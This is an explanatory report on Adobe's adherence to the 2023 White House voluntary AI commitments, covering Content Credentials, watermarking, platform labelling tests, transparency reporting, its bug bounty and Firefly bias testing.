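# Adobe and the 2023 White House Voluntary AI Commitments

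## What Adobe signed on 12 September 2023

Adobe is an American software company best known for the image editor Photoshop and the PDF file format. In March 2023 it launched Firefly, a family of generative AI models, starting with one that generates images from written descriptions. Adobe had already spent several years working on ways for viewers to find out where an image came from. In 2019 it co-founded the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) to get companies to label digital files, and in 2021 it co-founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes the open technical standard for the labels. Adobe calls these labels Content Credentials, and they consist of cryptographically signed provenance data (a record of where a file came from, which tools made it and how it changed). Firefly images already carried them when Adobe signed the White House commitments.

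On 12 September 2023, Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed eight voluntary commitments on AI safety, security and trust. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed an earlier version in July (Meyer, 2023, *Adobe wants victims of GenAI impersonation to sue the impersonator*). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and White House chief of staff Jeff Zients convened the September signatories for the announcement. The White House presented the commitments as "an important bridge to government action" and was already preparing an executive order on AI. Adobe already had a system running for one of the eight commitments and wanted help getting others to adopt it. Its general counsel, Dana Rao, said in Axios' *More tech companies take White House AI safety pledge* that Adobe had worked on responsible AI for four years and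 led the CAI: "We need that momentum from the White House to really push these initiatives."

Adobe also promoted its proposed Federal Anti-Impersonation Right (FAIR) Act that day, which would let artists seek damages from people who use AI to imitate their work or style for profit. Adobe found this protection missing from the commitments. Meyer noted that the bill would suit Adobe and other toolmakers, because artists would sue the impersonator rather than the tool's vendor. In June 2026, Adobe backed a bill in Congress with much the same aim, as it explained in *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need*.

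### The eight commitments

Adobe signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. In that document's numbering, a signer promises to:

1. Red-team its models, both internally and with independent experts. Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm.
2. Work toward sharing information with other companies and governments about risks and about attempts to get round safeguards.
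3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders. Weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and whoever has them can run it.
4. Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for instance by paying bounties.
5. Give users a way to understand whether audio or visual content is AI-generated.
6. Publish reports on significant new models, covering their limits, their safety evaluations and their effects on fairness and bias.
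7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and threats to privacy.
8. Develop and deploy advanced AI for problems such as climate change and cancer detection, and support education about AI.

Some of these commitments are much easier to check than others. It is easy to check whether a report on a new model exists, but almost any large software company could point to something it has done under commitment 8. Anyone judging Adobe should use the signed text, which is weaker than the White House announcement. In the announcement, the White House described security testing of AI systems "before their release" and mechanisms to ensure that users know when content is AI-generated. The signed text calls for red-teaming "for all major public releases" of models within scope, but doesn't explicitly require companies to finish it before release. It also calls for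 mechanisms that "enable users to understand" whether content is AI-generated, rather than ensure that they know.

### Commitment 5, clause by clause

Commitment 5 bears most directly on Adobe because Firefly was built to make images. The headline calls for "robust provenance, watermarking, or both". A watermark here is an invisible signal in a file's pixels or sound, which can survive when the file loses its metadata (the descriptive information stored with the content). The wording helps Adobe because a company can meet the commitment with provenance data alone. The text doesn't define "robust" or set a test for it, such as surviving a screenshot or an upload to a social network.

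The duty applies to publicly available systems within scope that a company introduces "after the watermarking system is developed". The sensible reading is that the duty starts once the company has a working mechanism of either kind. A literal reading would exempt any company that never built a watermark, which can hardly have been the intention. Adobe had a working mechanism for images on the day it signed, so it had no waiting period.

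Companies must also develop "tools or APIs" (an API is an interface through which other software can call a service) that determine whether a particular piece of content came from their own system. Adobe therefore has to recognise Firefly's output, but not images from other companies' models. The clause doesn't require the tool to be free, open to the public or accurate to any particular degree, although a purely internal tool would be hard to defend because the headline refers to users.

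The watermark or provenance data should identify the service or model that created the content. The service's name is enough without a version number, and the data need not identify the person who wrote the prompt. Signers also pledge to work with industry peers and standards bodies, "as appropriate", on a technical framework for distinguishing content made by users from content generated by AI. Adobe had been doing this through C2PA for two years, so this is probably the easiest part of the commitment for the company to demonstrate.

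The commitment exempts content that is "readily distinguishable from reality" and content that a company designs to be recognisable as its AI's output, such as the default voice of an AI assistant. A photorealistic street scene from Firefly is clearly covered, but a watercolour fox, a flat icon or a cartoon arguably is not, so Adobe could leave such images unlabelled and still meet the commitment. This makes the exemption wider than it looks, because illustrators and designers, who are core Adobe customers, want many images of this kind.

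### What changed between July and September

The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), describes the September commitments as "mirroring" those of July. The wording of commitment 5 is the same in both, but the clause on scope differs.

In the July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, such as GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. In the September text, they apply to models more powerful overall than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". The likely reason for the change is that several of the new signers did not lead the field. Under the July clause, such a company could have signed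 and gone years without these commitments applying to any of its models.

For Adobe, the commitments therefore exclude its best Firefly model of September 2023 but cover any later Firefly model that outperforms it, even if rivals sell something far better. Under the July clause, Adobe could have argued that its new model was only catching up. It is doubtful how well that argument would have worked for image models, though, because the July benchmark for images, DALL-E 2, dated from April 2022 and was no longer a high standard by the autumn of 2023.

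The September clause is ambiguous in two ways. "Current" may mean current on the day of signing, in which case every Firefly model better than the 2023 one counts, including a small, fast version that Adobe releases beside its flagship. Or it may mean current when the next model appears, in which case only a new flagship counts. The clause also gives no measure for "overall more powerful". The phrase works tolerably for successive image generators but badly for the video models Adobe later added to the family, since a video generator isn't obviously more or less powerful than an image generator. Treating a new kind of model as an advance seems closer to the purpose of the commitments, but a lawyer for Adobe could argue otherwise.

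The scope limit applies only to commitments 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which refer to models or systems in scope. The commitments on information sharing, research on societal risks and AI for great challenges mention no particular models, so they apply to Adobe whatever it releases, to the extent that any of the commitments are binding.

The White House also loosened the commitment on red-teaming. Both versions list risks that testers should take seriously: biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and societal risks such as bias. The September text adds "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". An image generator is little help in making a pathogen and can't copy itself to another server, so Adobe can set most of the list aside and concentrate on bias and discrimination. That is a reasonable change for a company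 like Adobe, though it leaves Adobe to decide what is relevant. Neither version lists fake pictures of real people, the harm that many people would name first for an image generator. The commitment covers them only through the word "misuse" in its headline.

A smaller addition makes red-teaming and information sharing subject to privacy law, regulations and "contractual obligations". A company with many business customers could cite those contracts when it prefers to keep something confidential.

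### What holds a signer to its word

The commitments are not legally binding, as Axios reported on the day of the signing. The text includes no penalty for a breach, no monitoring body and no reporting deadline. Commitments 1 and 6 come closest to a check, because they commit companies to publishing their red-teaming procedures and safety evaluations for significant new models. But each company writes its own reports in whatever format it chooses, and faces only criticism if it publishes nothing.

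Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, offers an indirect legal route to enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, has long used it against companies that broke promises in their own privacy policies, and could in principle treat a public promise about AI the same way. The FTC would have to show that Adobe's statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices, which is hard with wording such as "work toward" or "as appropriate". An unqualified claim about a product, such as a statement that every Firefly image carries Content Credentials, would be easier to challenge if it proved false. Adobe's legal exposure therefore comes much more from what it tells customers about its labels than from its signature of September 2023.

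### How long the commitments last

The commitments have no expiry date. The companies "intend" them to stay in effect until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. In 2023 the most likely source of such regulations was federal action, and the Biden administration issued Executive Order 14110 that October. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, describes it as "now defunct". The commitments predate the order and do not depend on it, so the revocation left them in place. Neither Adobe nor the White House has announced their withdrawal.

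California law now covers the subject of commitment 5. The California AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026, after the legislature postponed it from 1 January (Orrick, *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws*, 2025). On 30 September 2026 the governor signed an amendment, SB 1000, which took effect immediately. It removed a threshold of one million monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), so the Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California, as Adobe does with Firefly. The amendment also dropped the duty to offer users a visible label but kept the duty to embed a hidden one. The Act, in the text that CalMatters (2026) reproduces, is similar to commitment 5 but requires more on nearly every point.

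| | Commitment 5 | California's Act since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Robust provenance data, a watermark or both | A hidden disclosure that is permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible |
| Tool | Tools or APIs to recognise the company's own output | A free, public tool that accepts uploads or links and that other software can call |
| Identifier | The service or model | The provider, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier |
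| Standards | Work with peers and standards bodies "as appropriate" | The disclosure must comply or interoperate with widely recognised industry standards |
| Left out | Content readily told from reality | Minor modifications such as cropping or resizing |

*California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, lists later duties for other companies. From January 2027, large online platforms must let users inspect provenance data, and from 2028, new cameras and similar devices must embed it. The statute itself gives the effective date as 2 August, not 1 August.

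The European Union's AI Act imposes a parallel duty on providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for systems new to the EU market, and older systems had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Both dates have passed, so the duty now applies to Firefly models in the EU regardless of their age. Fines for companies can reach €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026). For Adobe, whose revenue exceeds $20 billion a year, 3% is more than $600 million.

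It is unclear whether commitment 5 has therefore lapsed, because the clause on duration doesn't specify whose regulations count. On a narrow reading, neither a state law nor a European one can end a promise to the White House, because the document was part of a federal programme. On a broad reading, the condition is now met for commitment 5, since the new rules cover the same content. The public would lose little in that case, because the law requires more than the promise did. The narrow reading seems better for a company that still wants credit for having signed. On either reading, the labelling rules don't cover red-teaming, the security of model weights or bug bounties, so it would be strange if they ended Adobe's promises about those.

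The Trump administration has also collected voluntary commitments from AI companies, but not from Adobe. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Only Nvidia was also in the second cohort. The accord calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. When officials met the signers again on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The 2023 commitments had no deadline of this kind. The White House's 3 December list included SpaceX instead of xAI and still omitted Adobe. The accord creates no new regulatory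 requirements, so it cannot trigger the clause on duration and does not affect Adobe's 2023 commitments.

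## Whether Content Credentials meet the watermarking and provenance commitment

When a user downloads an image generated on the Firefly website, Adobe's software writes a Content Credential into the file and notifies the user. Adobe described this process in *How Adobe designed its Firefly generative AI model with transparency and disclosure*, a March 2024 case study for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that publishes guidance on synthetic media. The credential identifies the image as AI-generated and gives the model and its version, the issuer (Adobe Inc.), the date, the app and a short list of actions. It contains no personal details unless the user adds them.

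*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that C2PA calls such a record a manifest and binds it to the file cryptographically. The software computes a hash of the image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the record with a private key. A certificate ties that key to Adobe. Anyone can check that Adobe signed the record and that the image hasn't changed since. Neither check shows that a picture is truthful, which *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) raises as an objection to C2PA. The objection matters less here, because commitment 5 concerns only whether AI made the content.

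The user can read the record by dropping the file into Verify, a free public website, or Inspect, a similar tool that Adobe now points people to. The user then posts the street scene on a social network, which re-encodes the image and discards the metadata, including the manifest. The picture looks the same. Someone who saves the posted copy can recover the record in two ways.

One is Adobe's invisible watermark, TrustMark, which hides 100 bits in small changes to an image's pixels. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *TrustMark FAQ*, about 30 of those bits correct reading errors, leaving around 70 for an identifier. That is far too few to hold the record itself, so the identifier is used to look up a copy in a database. The mark usually survives compression, screenshots and cropping of up to about a fifth of the image. It doesn't work on video or vector graphics, and image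 processing can remove it. TrustMark's developers publish removal code because an editor who updates an image may need to replace the old mark. Someone could also copy the mark from a Firefly image onto a real photograph, and a lookup would then return the wrong record.

The other way is to use a fingerprint, a code that software computes from what the picture looks like and compares with stored codes to find a close match. Platforms can't strip the fingerprint because it isn't stored in the file, but a heavy edit can prevent a match, and a search loose enough to tolerate edits may return a different, similar picture. Adobe also uses fingerprints to catch copied watermarks. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials* explains that the signed record contains a fingerprint of the original image, which the software compares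 with the image being checked.

Both methods fail if nobody stored the record. Andy Parsons, who runs the CAI at Adobe, acknowledged this in a written statement to a Senate forum on 8 November 2023. He wrote that Verify can recover a stripped credential "if the Content Credentials were stored in the cloud" (Parsons, 2023, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*).

### Robustness

Whether Adobe meets the headline of commitment 5 depends on what a "robust" label has to withstand. The signature protects well against forgery, since changing the word "Firefly" to "camera" invalidates it. But the metadata alone is weak against removal. Adobe conceded in its Partnership on AI case study that malicious parties can remove even signed metadata, and platforms routinely remove it without malicious intent.

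Adobe gave two remedies in the case study. It already stored the provenance data, but not the image, in its Content Credentials cloud so that people could look it up by fingerprint. It also said it would add a highly resilient watermark "in the next iteration of Firefly image generation". Adobe argued that combining metadata, a watermark and a fingerprint was far better than using any one alone.

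Adobe released its next generator, Firefly Image 3, in April 2024. There is no public sign that it or any later version included the watermark. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined the documentation and output of 50 image generators and found invisible watermarks in eight, not including Firefly. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) checked files from Firefly Image 5 and Firefly Video in September 2026 and found C2PA metadata in both, but no other machine-readable mark. Neither paper reports running a TrustMark decoder, so an undisclosed watermark remains possible. But Adobe's August 2026 FAQ on labelling doesn't mention one, and Adobe would have good reason to disclose it if it had kept this promise. The TrustMark decoder is public, so anyone could test a new Firefly image for a TrustMark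 watermark in a few minutes.

Adobe released a free web app that lets creators sign their own images, audio and video with credentials that combine signed metadata, an invisible watermark and a fingerprint. Adobe (2024) announced the app on 8 October 2024 and said people could recover the credentials even from a screenshot. Adobe later offered persistent watermarks to business customers as an option, according to *Content authenticity arrives for enterprises*. A photographer who signs a real photograph can therefore get a more durable label than the one Adobe documents for Firefly's output, although only Firefly's output falls under commitment 5.

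The case for robustness therefore depends on the stored copy, and Adobe has become vaguer about whether it keeps one. In March 2024 it wrote that Firefly used the cloud store, but on its help page in April 2026 it said only that credentials for Firefly assets "may be stored" there. Firefly has a reasonable claim to robust provenance if Adobe stores a record for every image. If it stores records for only some, the rest lose their label the first time they are uploaded to a site that strips metadata, which is hard to call robust. The commitment sets no test, so Adobe isn't clearly in breach, but it chose the weaker of two designs it already had.

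Adobe also relies on its users to keep labels in place. Its user guidelines (Adobe, 2026), updated on 15 May, forbid them to "remove, alter, or disable any Content Credentials", and Adobe reserves the right to close the accounts of people who break the rules. The ban, which Somantix Ledger's *Adobe Content Credentials Get Some Teeth* treated as new, was new to the guidelines, but Adobe's separate terms for generative AI already contained a similar one when Adobe wrote the case study in 2024. Users must leave credentials in place, but Adobe promises only that it "may" attach them. The ban also does little to stop forgers, who have already decided to deceive people.

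### Recognising Firefly's own output

Adobe's Verify and Inspect tools address the clause on recognising a signer's own content. They do this well when a file's Content Credentials are intact, and can still do it after the credentials are stripped if they find a stored record.

If they find none, the tool has nothing to show, and the user can't tell whether the image came from a camera, another company's model, or Firefly with its record lost. A participant on Adobe's user forum described a similar problem in November 2024, in the thread *Invisible watermarking in AI generated images* (2024). The participant had opened a Firefly image in an editor and saved it again without changes, and the checking tool no longer recognised it. A volunteer who replied thought no foolproof method existed. This is one anecdote, and the participant may not have tried the recovery search, but it is exactly the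 case the clause addresses.

Adobe could close the gap by storing a fingerprint of every output. The database would be large, because users had generated more than 13 billion images by October 2024, according to Adobe, and false matches would become more of a problem as it grew. Putting a watermark in every image would be cheaper. Google and OpenAI both offer tools that look for their own signals, and in the September 2026 tests those were the signals that generally survived processing by platforms. Adobe meets this clause only for files that still have their metadata or have a stored record.

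The two remaining requirements are easier to meet. Commitment 5 requires the name of the service or model, which Firefly's record includes. Since August 2026 the metadata may also include the time of generation and a unique identifier. Adobe meets the clause on industry peers through its work on C2PA, for which it also provides free open-source tools. The commitment doesn't require a government or international standard, though *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* objects that C2PA is an industry effort and not such a standard.

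### Which content gets a label

Adobe wrote in the case study that it had decided early on to embed a credential in "every asset produced with Firefly". Seven months later, in a press release on 14 October 2024, it wrote that credentials "are applied to select Firefly-powered features across Creative Cloud", its suite of apps that includes Photoshop and Illustrator.

The two statements are compatible if "produced with Firefly" means produced on the Firefly website. Adobe has described roughly this arrangement, in which credentials are generally optional but are automatic on the website and for content that other software requests through Firefly's APIs. Most readers of the case study would have taken the phrase to cover more than the website, because Photoshop's Generative Fill, which adds objects to a photograph from a written prompt, also runs on Firefly.

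Adobe's account has changed most for Generative Fill. On a help page dated 23 October 2024, Adobe (2024) listed it among the features that received credentials automatically. By April 2026, Adobe promised them on the equivalent page only where Firefly had generated "100% of the pixels". It is unclear whether the product changed or only the description. Under the later wording, a wholly synthetic street scene would get an automatic label, but a real photograph of a street with a synthetic politician added might not. The second picture is more dangerous, yet commitment 5 would not cover it if read narrowly as applying only to content created entirely by AI.

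In August 2026 Adobe replaced this patchwork. It began automatically attaching C2PA metadata to content that users generate or edit with generative AI across its creative, document and marketing software, according to its *Generative AI content transparency*. Users can't switch the metadata off. Older content isn't labelled retroactively, though files from the Firefly website and other apps that already attached credentials keep theirs. In *Release Notes* for a test version of Photoshop, dated 20 August, Adobe community manager CShubert (2026) announced that Firefly images now received their signatures from production infrastructure, "so authenticity data is applied reliably". The same update fixed bugs that had lost credentials when a user undid a step or went offline during a save.

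The independent September 2026 audit found readable credentials in one image file and one video file, which supports Adobe's account for those two types. Adobe announced labels for its first video features, including Text to Video, in *5–Year anniversary of the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2024). Audio is less certain because the audit tested no audio files, although Adobe lists audio among the supported types in the August 2026 rollout. TrustMark offers no fallback for audio because it works only on images.

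Firefly also offers other companies' models, including image and video models from Google, OpenAI and Runway and an audio model from ElevenLabs. Adobe requires these partners to apply Content Credentials, according to The Letter Two's *Adobe Unveils Firefly 5 With Photorealistic Images and Layered Prompt-Based Editing* (2025), and SiliconANGLE (2025) had already reported automatic labels for partner models that April. The 2026 rollout covers "supported" third-party models, so it may exclude some. Adobe appears to be doing more than it promised by including any of them. The commitment probably doesn't cover third-party models, because its scope clause compares new models with those the signer itself produced.

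Commitment 5 concerns only what a signatory company's AI systems produce, so it doesn't cover credentials that people choose to add to their own work. Photographers can sign pictures in Lightroom, for example, and artists can attach their names and a request that AI companies not train on their work. Adobe often presents these credentials alongside its labelling of AI output, and they may well be useful, but the number of people who sign their own photographs doesn't show whether Adobe has met the commitment.

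### Provenance, detection and the platforms

Parsons's Senate statement contains Adobe's fullest argument for this approach. He wrote that automated deepfake detectors make too many mistakes for the public to rely on and often produce results only after millions of people have seen the fake. He also thought a bare "AI" label would soon mean little because almost all content would involve some AI editing. His example was a candidate who uses AI to remove distracting objects from the background of a photo of her shaking hands with voters. The photo still accurately shows the handshake, and a record of the edits lets viewers judge that for themselves.

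Adobe argues that the law should stop platforms from stripping provenance data. Parsons asked Congress to require that the data stay with content wherever it goes, and Adobe repeated the request in 2024, asking lawmakers to make platforms "carry and display" it. Adobe also pointed to voluntary progress. Its *Authenticity in the age of AI*, published in September 2024, reported that TikTok would label AI content that arrived with credentials, that LinkedIn would display credentials and that Meta had joined C2PA's steering committee.

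Two years later the results are mixed. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of 40 platforms' policies, found nine platforms that describe looking for credentials or similar signals, including Behance, which Adobe owns. To test what platforms do in practice, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools to four large platforms on 21 September 2026 and counted the automatic labels 24 hours later.

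| Platform | All uploads labelled | Firefly image | Firefly video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | Labelled | Labelled |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | Not labelled | Labelled |
| X | 7 of 17 | Not labelled | Not labelled |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | Not tested | Labelled |

Firefly's files got a label in four of seven uploads, close to the overall rate of 61%. The test used one account on one day, so the figures for any single tool are uncertain. The labelling rates were higher than in an earlier 2026 test by Alexios Mantzarlis for the publication Indicator, in which Instagram labelled only 14% of files from Meta, Google and OpenAI. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts again, most of the original signals were gone, so a platform can read a credential and show a label but still pass on the file without its provenance data.

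Adobe is therefore right that platforms are a large part of the problem, and a legal duty would help. California's rule for large platforms, due in January 2027, partly creates one. But Adobe's reply is weaker because the signals that Google's and OpenAI's tools detect mostly survived uploads to the same platforms in the same week. Adobe says its own watermark can survive uploads too, and it could add that watermark to Firefly's images without waiting for Congress.

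The case against detection has held up less well. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found a sharp rise in the share of labelled posts among its uploads from that summer, though they couldn't establish the cause. Much of Parsons's complaint about timing also doesn't apply to a detector that runs at upload. His point about errors is still relevant, because YouTube lets creators remove a label that its detector applied, but not one based on more reliable signals. Platforms seem to be settling on using both methods and treating provenance as the better evidence when it is available.

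Provenance data is often missing. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for posts using terms such as "war" and "politician" and identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which carried a platform's AI label. People who want to deceive can strip the metadata or use a generator that never adds any. In the 2025 study, only 19 of the 50 generators marked their images in machine-readable form. In the case study, Adobe hopes that credentials will become so common that their absence "will become an indicator that something deserves a second look". *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that this would require nearly all content, real and synthetic, to have credentials and hosts everywhere to preserve them. In its TrustMark FAQ, the CAI is more cautious than Adobe was and concedes that missing provenance data "does not directly carry any trust signal".

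### What the pledge changed

Adobe was already labelling Firefly's images when it signed the White House commitments, so very little of this system exists because of them. In the case study, Adobe lists the commitments with its own ethics principles and Partnership on AI's framework as places where it had set out its goals, but it doesn't credit the commitments with any particular feature.

The improvements since September 2023 also don't show that the pledge influenced Adobe. Adobe added labels for video because it launched a video model, and it introduced durable credentials in October 2024 for creators who wanted recognition for their work. The watermark for Firefly would have been the clearest step beyond what Adobe already had, but there is no sign that Adobe delivered it. When Adobe eventually made labels compulsory across its software, it cited California and EU laws as the reason.

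The pledge may have mattered more for its effect on other companies. By September 2024, four of the July signers (Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta) had joined C2PA's steering committee, which is the momentum Dana Rao had asked the White House for. However, the EU was finishing its AI Act in the same months, and any of the four might have joined because of the Act alone.

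## What Adobe has published about keeping its commitments

A week after the signing, Dana Rao praised the commitments on the blog of BSA (2023), a software trade group, as "a strong foundation for ensuring the responsible development of AI". Adobe doesn't seem to have published a report since then on how it has kept them. A search of its websites in late 2026 found no document that goes through the eight commitments.

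A report by Adobe on its commitments would most likely be listed in *Responsible AI at Adobe*, an index that the company last updated on 6 September 2026. The index lists 26 documents, most of them security overviews and fact sheets for business customers. Judging by the titles, none appears to be a report on the commitments, a set of red-team results or a model card (a standard summary of what a model can do, where it fails and how its maker tested it). A search could have missed a report, but Adobe would have little reason to hide one. Researchers who scored the signers in 2025 named eight companies with public material of this kind, and Adobe wasn't one of them. Anthropic, which signed in July 2023, keeps a public page that lists its voluntary commitments and describes what it has done under each.

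Adobe has not written a report on all eight commitments, and the signed text doesn't require one. Commitment 6 does require reports on significant new models, which, under the White House text, should include the results of adversarial testing. The information Adobe has published instead is scattered across documents it wrote for other purposes.

### Reports that others asked for

Adobe's March 2024 case study comes closest to a report on the commitments because it mentions them by name. Partnership on AI collects such studies from supporters of its framework for synthetic media. In this one, Adobe answers the question of whether companies can build disclosure into the design of a generative model. The study is therefore relevant to commitment 5 but omits red-team findings, bias measurements and the security of model weights. Adobe wrote it before launching a video model.

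Adobe reports more regularly to the EU. In June 2022, 15 months before the White House signing, it joined the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, a set of voluntary pledges for platforms, advertisers and technology companies. The code became part of the framework of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, on 1 July 2025. According to the European Commission, signatories that aren't platforms report once a year. Adobe probably reports on these pledges and not on the White House ones because the EU gives it a form to fill in and a deadline, and the White House did not.

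Most of the AI-related material in Adobe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* report for 2024 is about Content Credentials. They appear under pledge 15, on transparency about AI systems, and pledge 20, on tools for checking where content came from. Adobe wrote that it automatically labels content that is "wholly generated" with Firefly, which is the narrower of the two descriptions it has given of what it labels. It also listed other organisations' progress, such as the BBC's labels on news images and Sony's support for the standard in three cameras.

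The report for 2024 also contains some evidence on other White House commitments, although Adobe doesn't present it that way. The CAI added generative AI to its media literacy lessons in February 2024, which fits the promise in commitment 8 to support education about AI. Adobe also took part in the code's subgroup on generative AI, which could count towards information sharing under commitment 2, but Adobe didn't describe what it shared there.

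Adobe's reporting is weakest on numbers. Adobe left blank the fields for how many people had used the lessons, and gave no figure for how many Firefly files carried a credential or still had one after an upload. Its few statistics concern its advertising business, which had blocked 15 web domains for spreading false information. The web version, Adobe's *Report March 2025* (2025), omits pledge 15 and moves the account of Firefly's labels to pledge 20. Adobe also left blank the question there about whether it plans further measures on provenance in the next six months.

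The summary of Adobe's *Report March 2026* (2026) is much like the previous one. Adobe reported that the CAI's membership had grown from more than 4,000 to more than 5,500. The summary no longer includes news about companies adopting the standard or mentions Adobe's pledges under the EU AI Pact, another voluntary scheme. Membership shows how widely Adobe has promoted the standard but doesn't measure how well Firefly's own labels work, which is what commitment 5 is about.

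Adobe describes Content Credentials in both summaries as a combination of signed metadata, fingerprinting and watermarking. There is no public sign that Firefly's images carry a watermark, but a reader would reasonably conclude from this description that they carry all three.

Adobe does publish statistics when a law requires them. On 27 February 2026, it released its first transparency report under the Digital Services Act, with figures on how it moderated content on its services during 2025 (Adobe, 2026). But none of the eight commitments covers content moderation as such.

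### The bug bounty

Adobe's public record is best on commitment 4, which asks signers to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Adobe included its AI systems in its existing bug bounty programme. The White House text allows this as an alternative to setting up bounties, contests or prizes for reports of weaknesses such as unsafe behaviour.

On 1 May 2024, Adobe opened Firefly and Content Credentials to members of its private bug bounty programme, with rewards of $100 to $10,000 depending on the type and severity of the flaw. Crouse (2024) reported in *Adobe Adds Firefly and Content Credentials to Bug Bounty Program* that Adobe particularly wanted to fix flaws that let people attach false credentials to a file. Rewarding people who find these flaws also supports commitment 5, since a forged credential could pass off a Firefly image as a photograph.

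On 25 July 2024, Adobe began paying people who reported flaws through its public channel, as Adobe manager Daniel Ventura announced in *Adobe Transforms Public Vulnerability Disclosure Program into a Paid Bug Bounty Program*. Previously, only researchers in its private programme earned money. Firefly and Adobe's implementation of Content Credentials were both eligible, and valid reports about either earned an extra 10% until the end of the year. The private programme had received 317 unique reports and paid out more than $200,000 in the previous three months. Ventura didn't give separate figures for Firefly, so nobody outside Adobe can tell whether researchers found much wrong with it. He didn't mention the White House either. The timing is consistent with Adobe acting on its commitment, but Google had added generative AI to its own bounty programme in October 2023, so Adobe may have been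 following the industry.

Adobe raised the top reward for flaws in its AI features to $15,000 on 11 May 2026. The new "AI Bonus Tier" covered Firefly's image, video and custom models, and the assistants in Acrobat, Photoshop and Express. Ten days later Adobe held a live hacking event at the Ekoparty security conference in Miami. Ekoparty offered headphones, a Lego set and portable speakers as prizes for the three best sets of findings on AI.

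On 4 August 2026 the bounty company Intigriti announced that it would take over the programme from HackerOne, according to Barlow (2026), in *Intigriti named new provider for Adobe's Bug Bounty Program*. The move took effect on 1 September, and Adobe promised to honour rewards for earlier reports as originally communicated. The highest reward is still $15,000, but the new table has four tiers, and the third tier's maximum is only $5,000. Adobe doesn't show publicly which tier now applies to AI findings.

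All this satisfies the wording of commitment 4. It is less clear whether the programme pays for reports of unsafe behaviour, such as Firefly producing a degrading picture of a real person. Adobe asks for vulnerabilities "that may affect the security or privacy of Adobe customers", and the person in the picture may not be a customer. The severity scale runs from 0.1 to 10 and closely resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry method that rates damage to a computer system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, none of which a racist caricature would affect.

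Some of Adobe's wording suggests the opposite. In its May 2026 announcement, Adobe invited reports on everything "from prompt injection to model abuse" and encouraged researchers to evaluate "model behavior under adversarial conditions". (In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads so that the model will follow them.) Adobe also mentioned a list of AI findings that it won't pay for. That list would probably answer the question, but it isn't in the announcement or on the public view of the Intigriti page.

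The prizes in Miami went to findings that matched a list of the ten main risks of language model applications, published by the security non-profit OWASP. Adobe had pointed researchers to the same list in 2024. It includes prompt injection, leaked data and unauthorised code execution, and it suits Adobe's chat assistants better than an image generator. The programme therefore seems to focus on security flaws, and researchers probably earn money for finding harmful output only when it results from a technical attack.

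Users can report harmful pictures inside Firefly, on a form whose options include "Harmful", "Biased" and "Nudity/Sexual content". Adobe describes this as a feedback tool and doesn't mention payment. It works well enough for ordinary users, but a skilled researcher has little reason to spend a week looking for ways around Firefly's filters.

### Red-teaming, safety and bias

*Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI*, an undated Adobe article about its work around Firefly's launch, is the fullest public account of the company's own testing and relates to commitments 1, 6 and 7. Staff deliberately entered harmful prompts and looked at how often the results could hurt marginalised groups. They also checked for harm from innocent prompts, for deliberate abuse and for exaggerated stereotypes. In total, Adobe's teams assessed more than 25,000 prompts, 50,000 images and 3,700 pieces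 of feedback.

The article describes what Adobe changed as a result. Firefly refuses some prompts and removes words from others. When a user asks for the American television host Vanna White dancing, it drops her name and draws "a woman dancing." This helps prevent fake pictures of real people, but only those whose names Adobe has thought to block. Adobe also adjusts unspecific prompts such as "woman" so that the people shown reflect the population of the user's region. After complaints on social media that the term "drag queen" gave unreliable results, staff wrote a set of test prompts about gender identity and used it to train the model.

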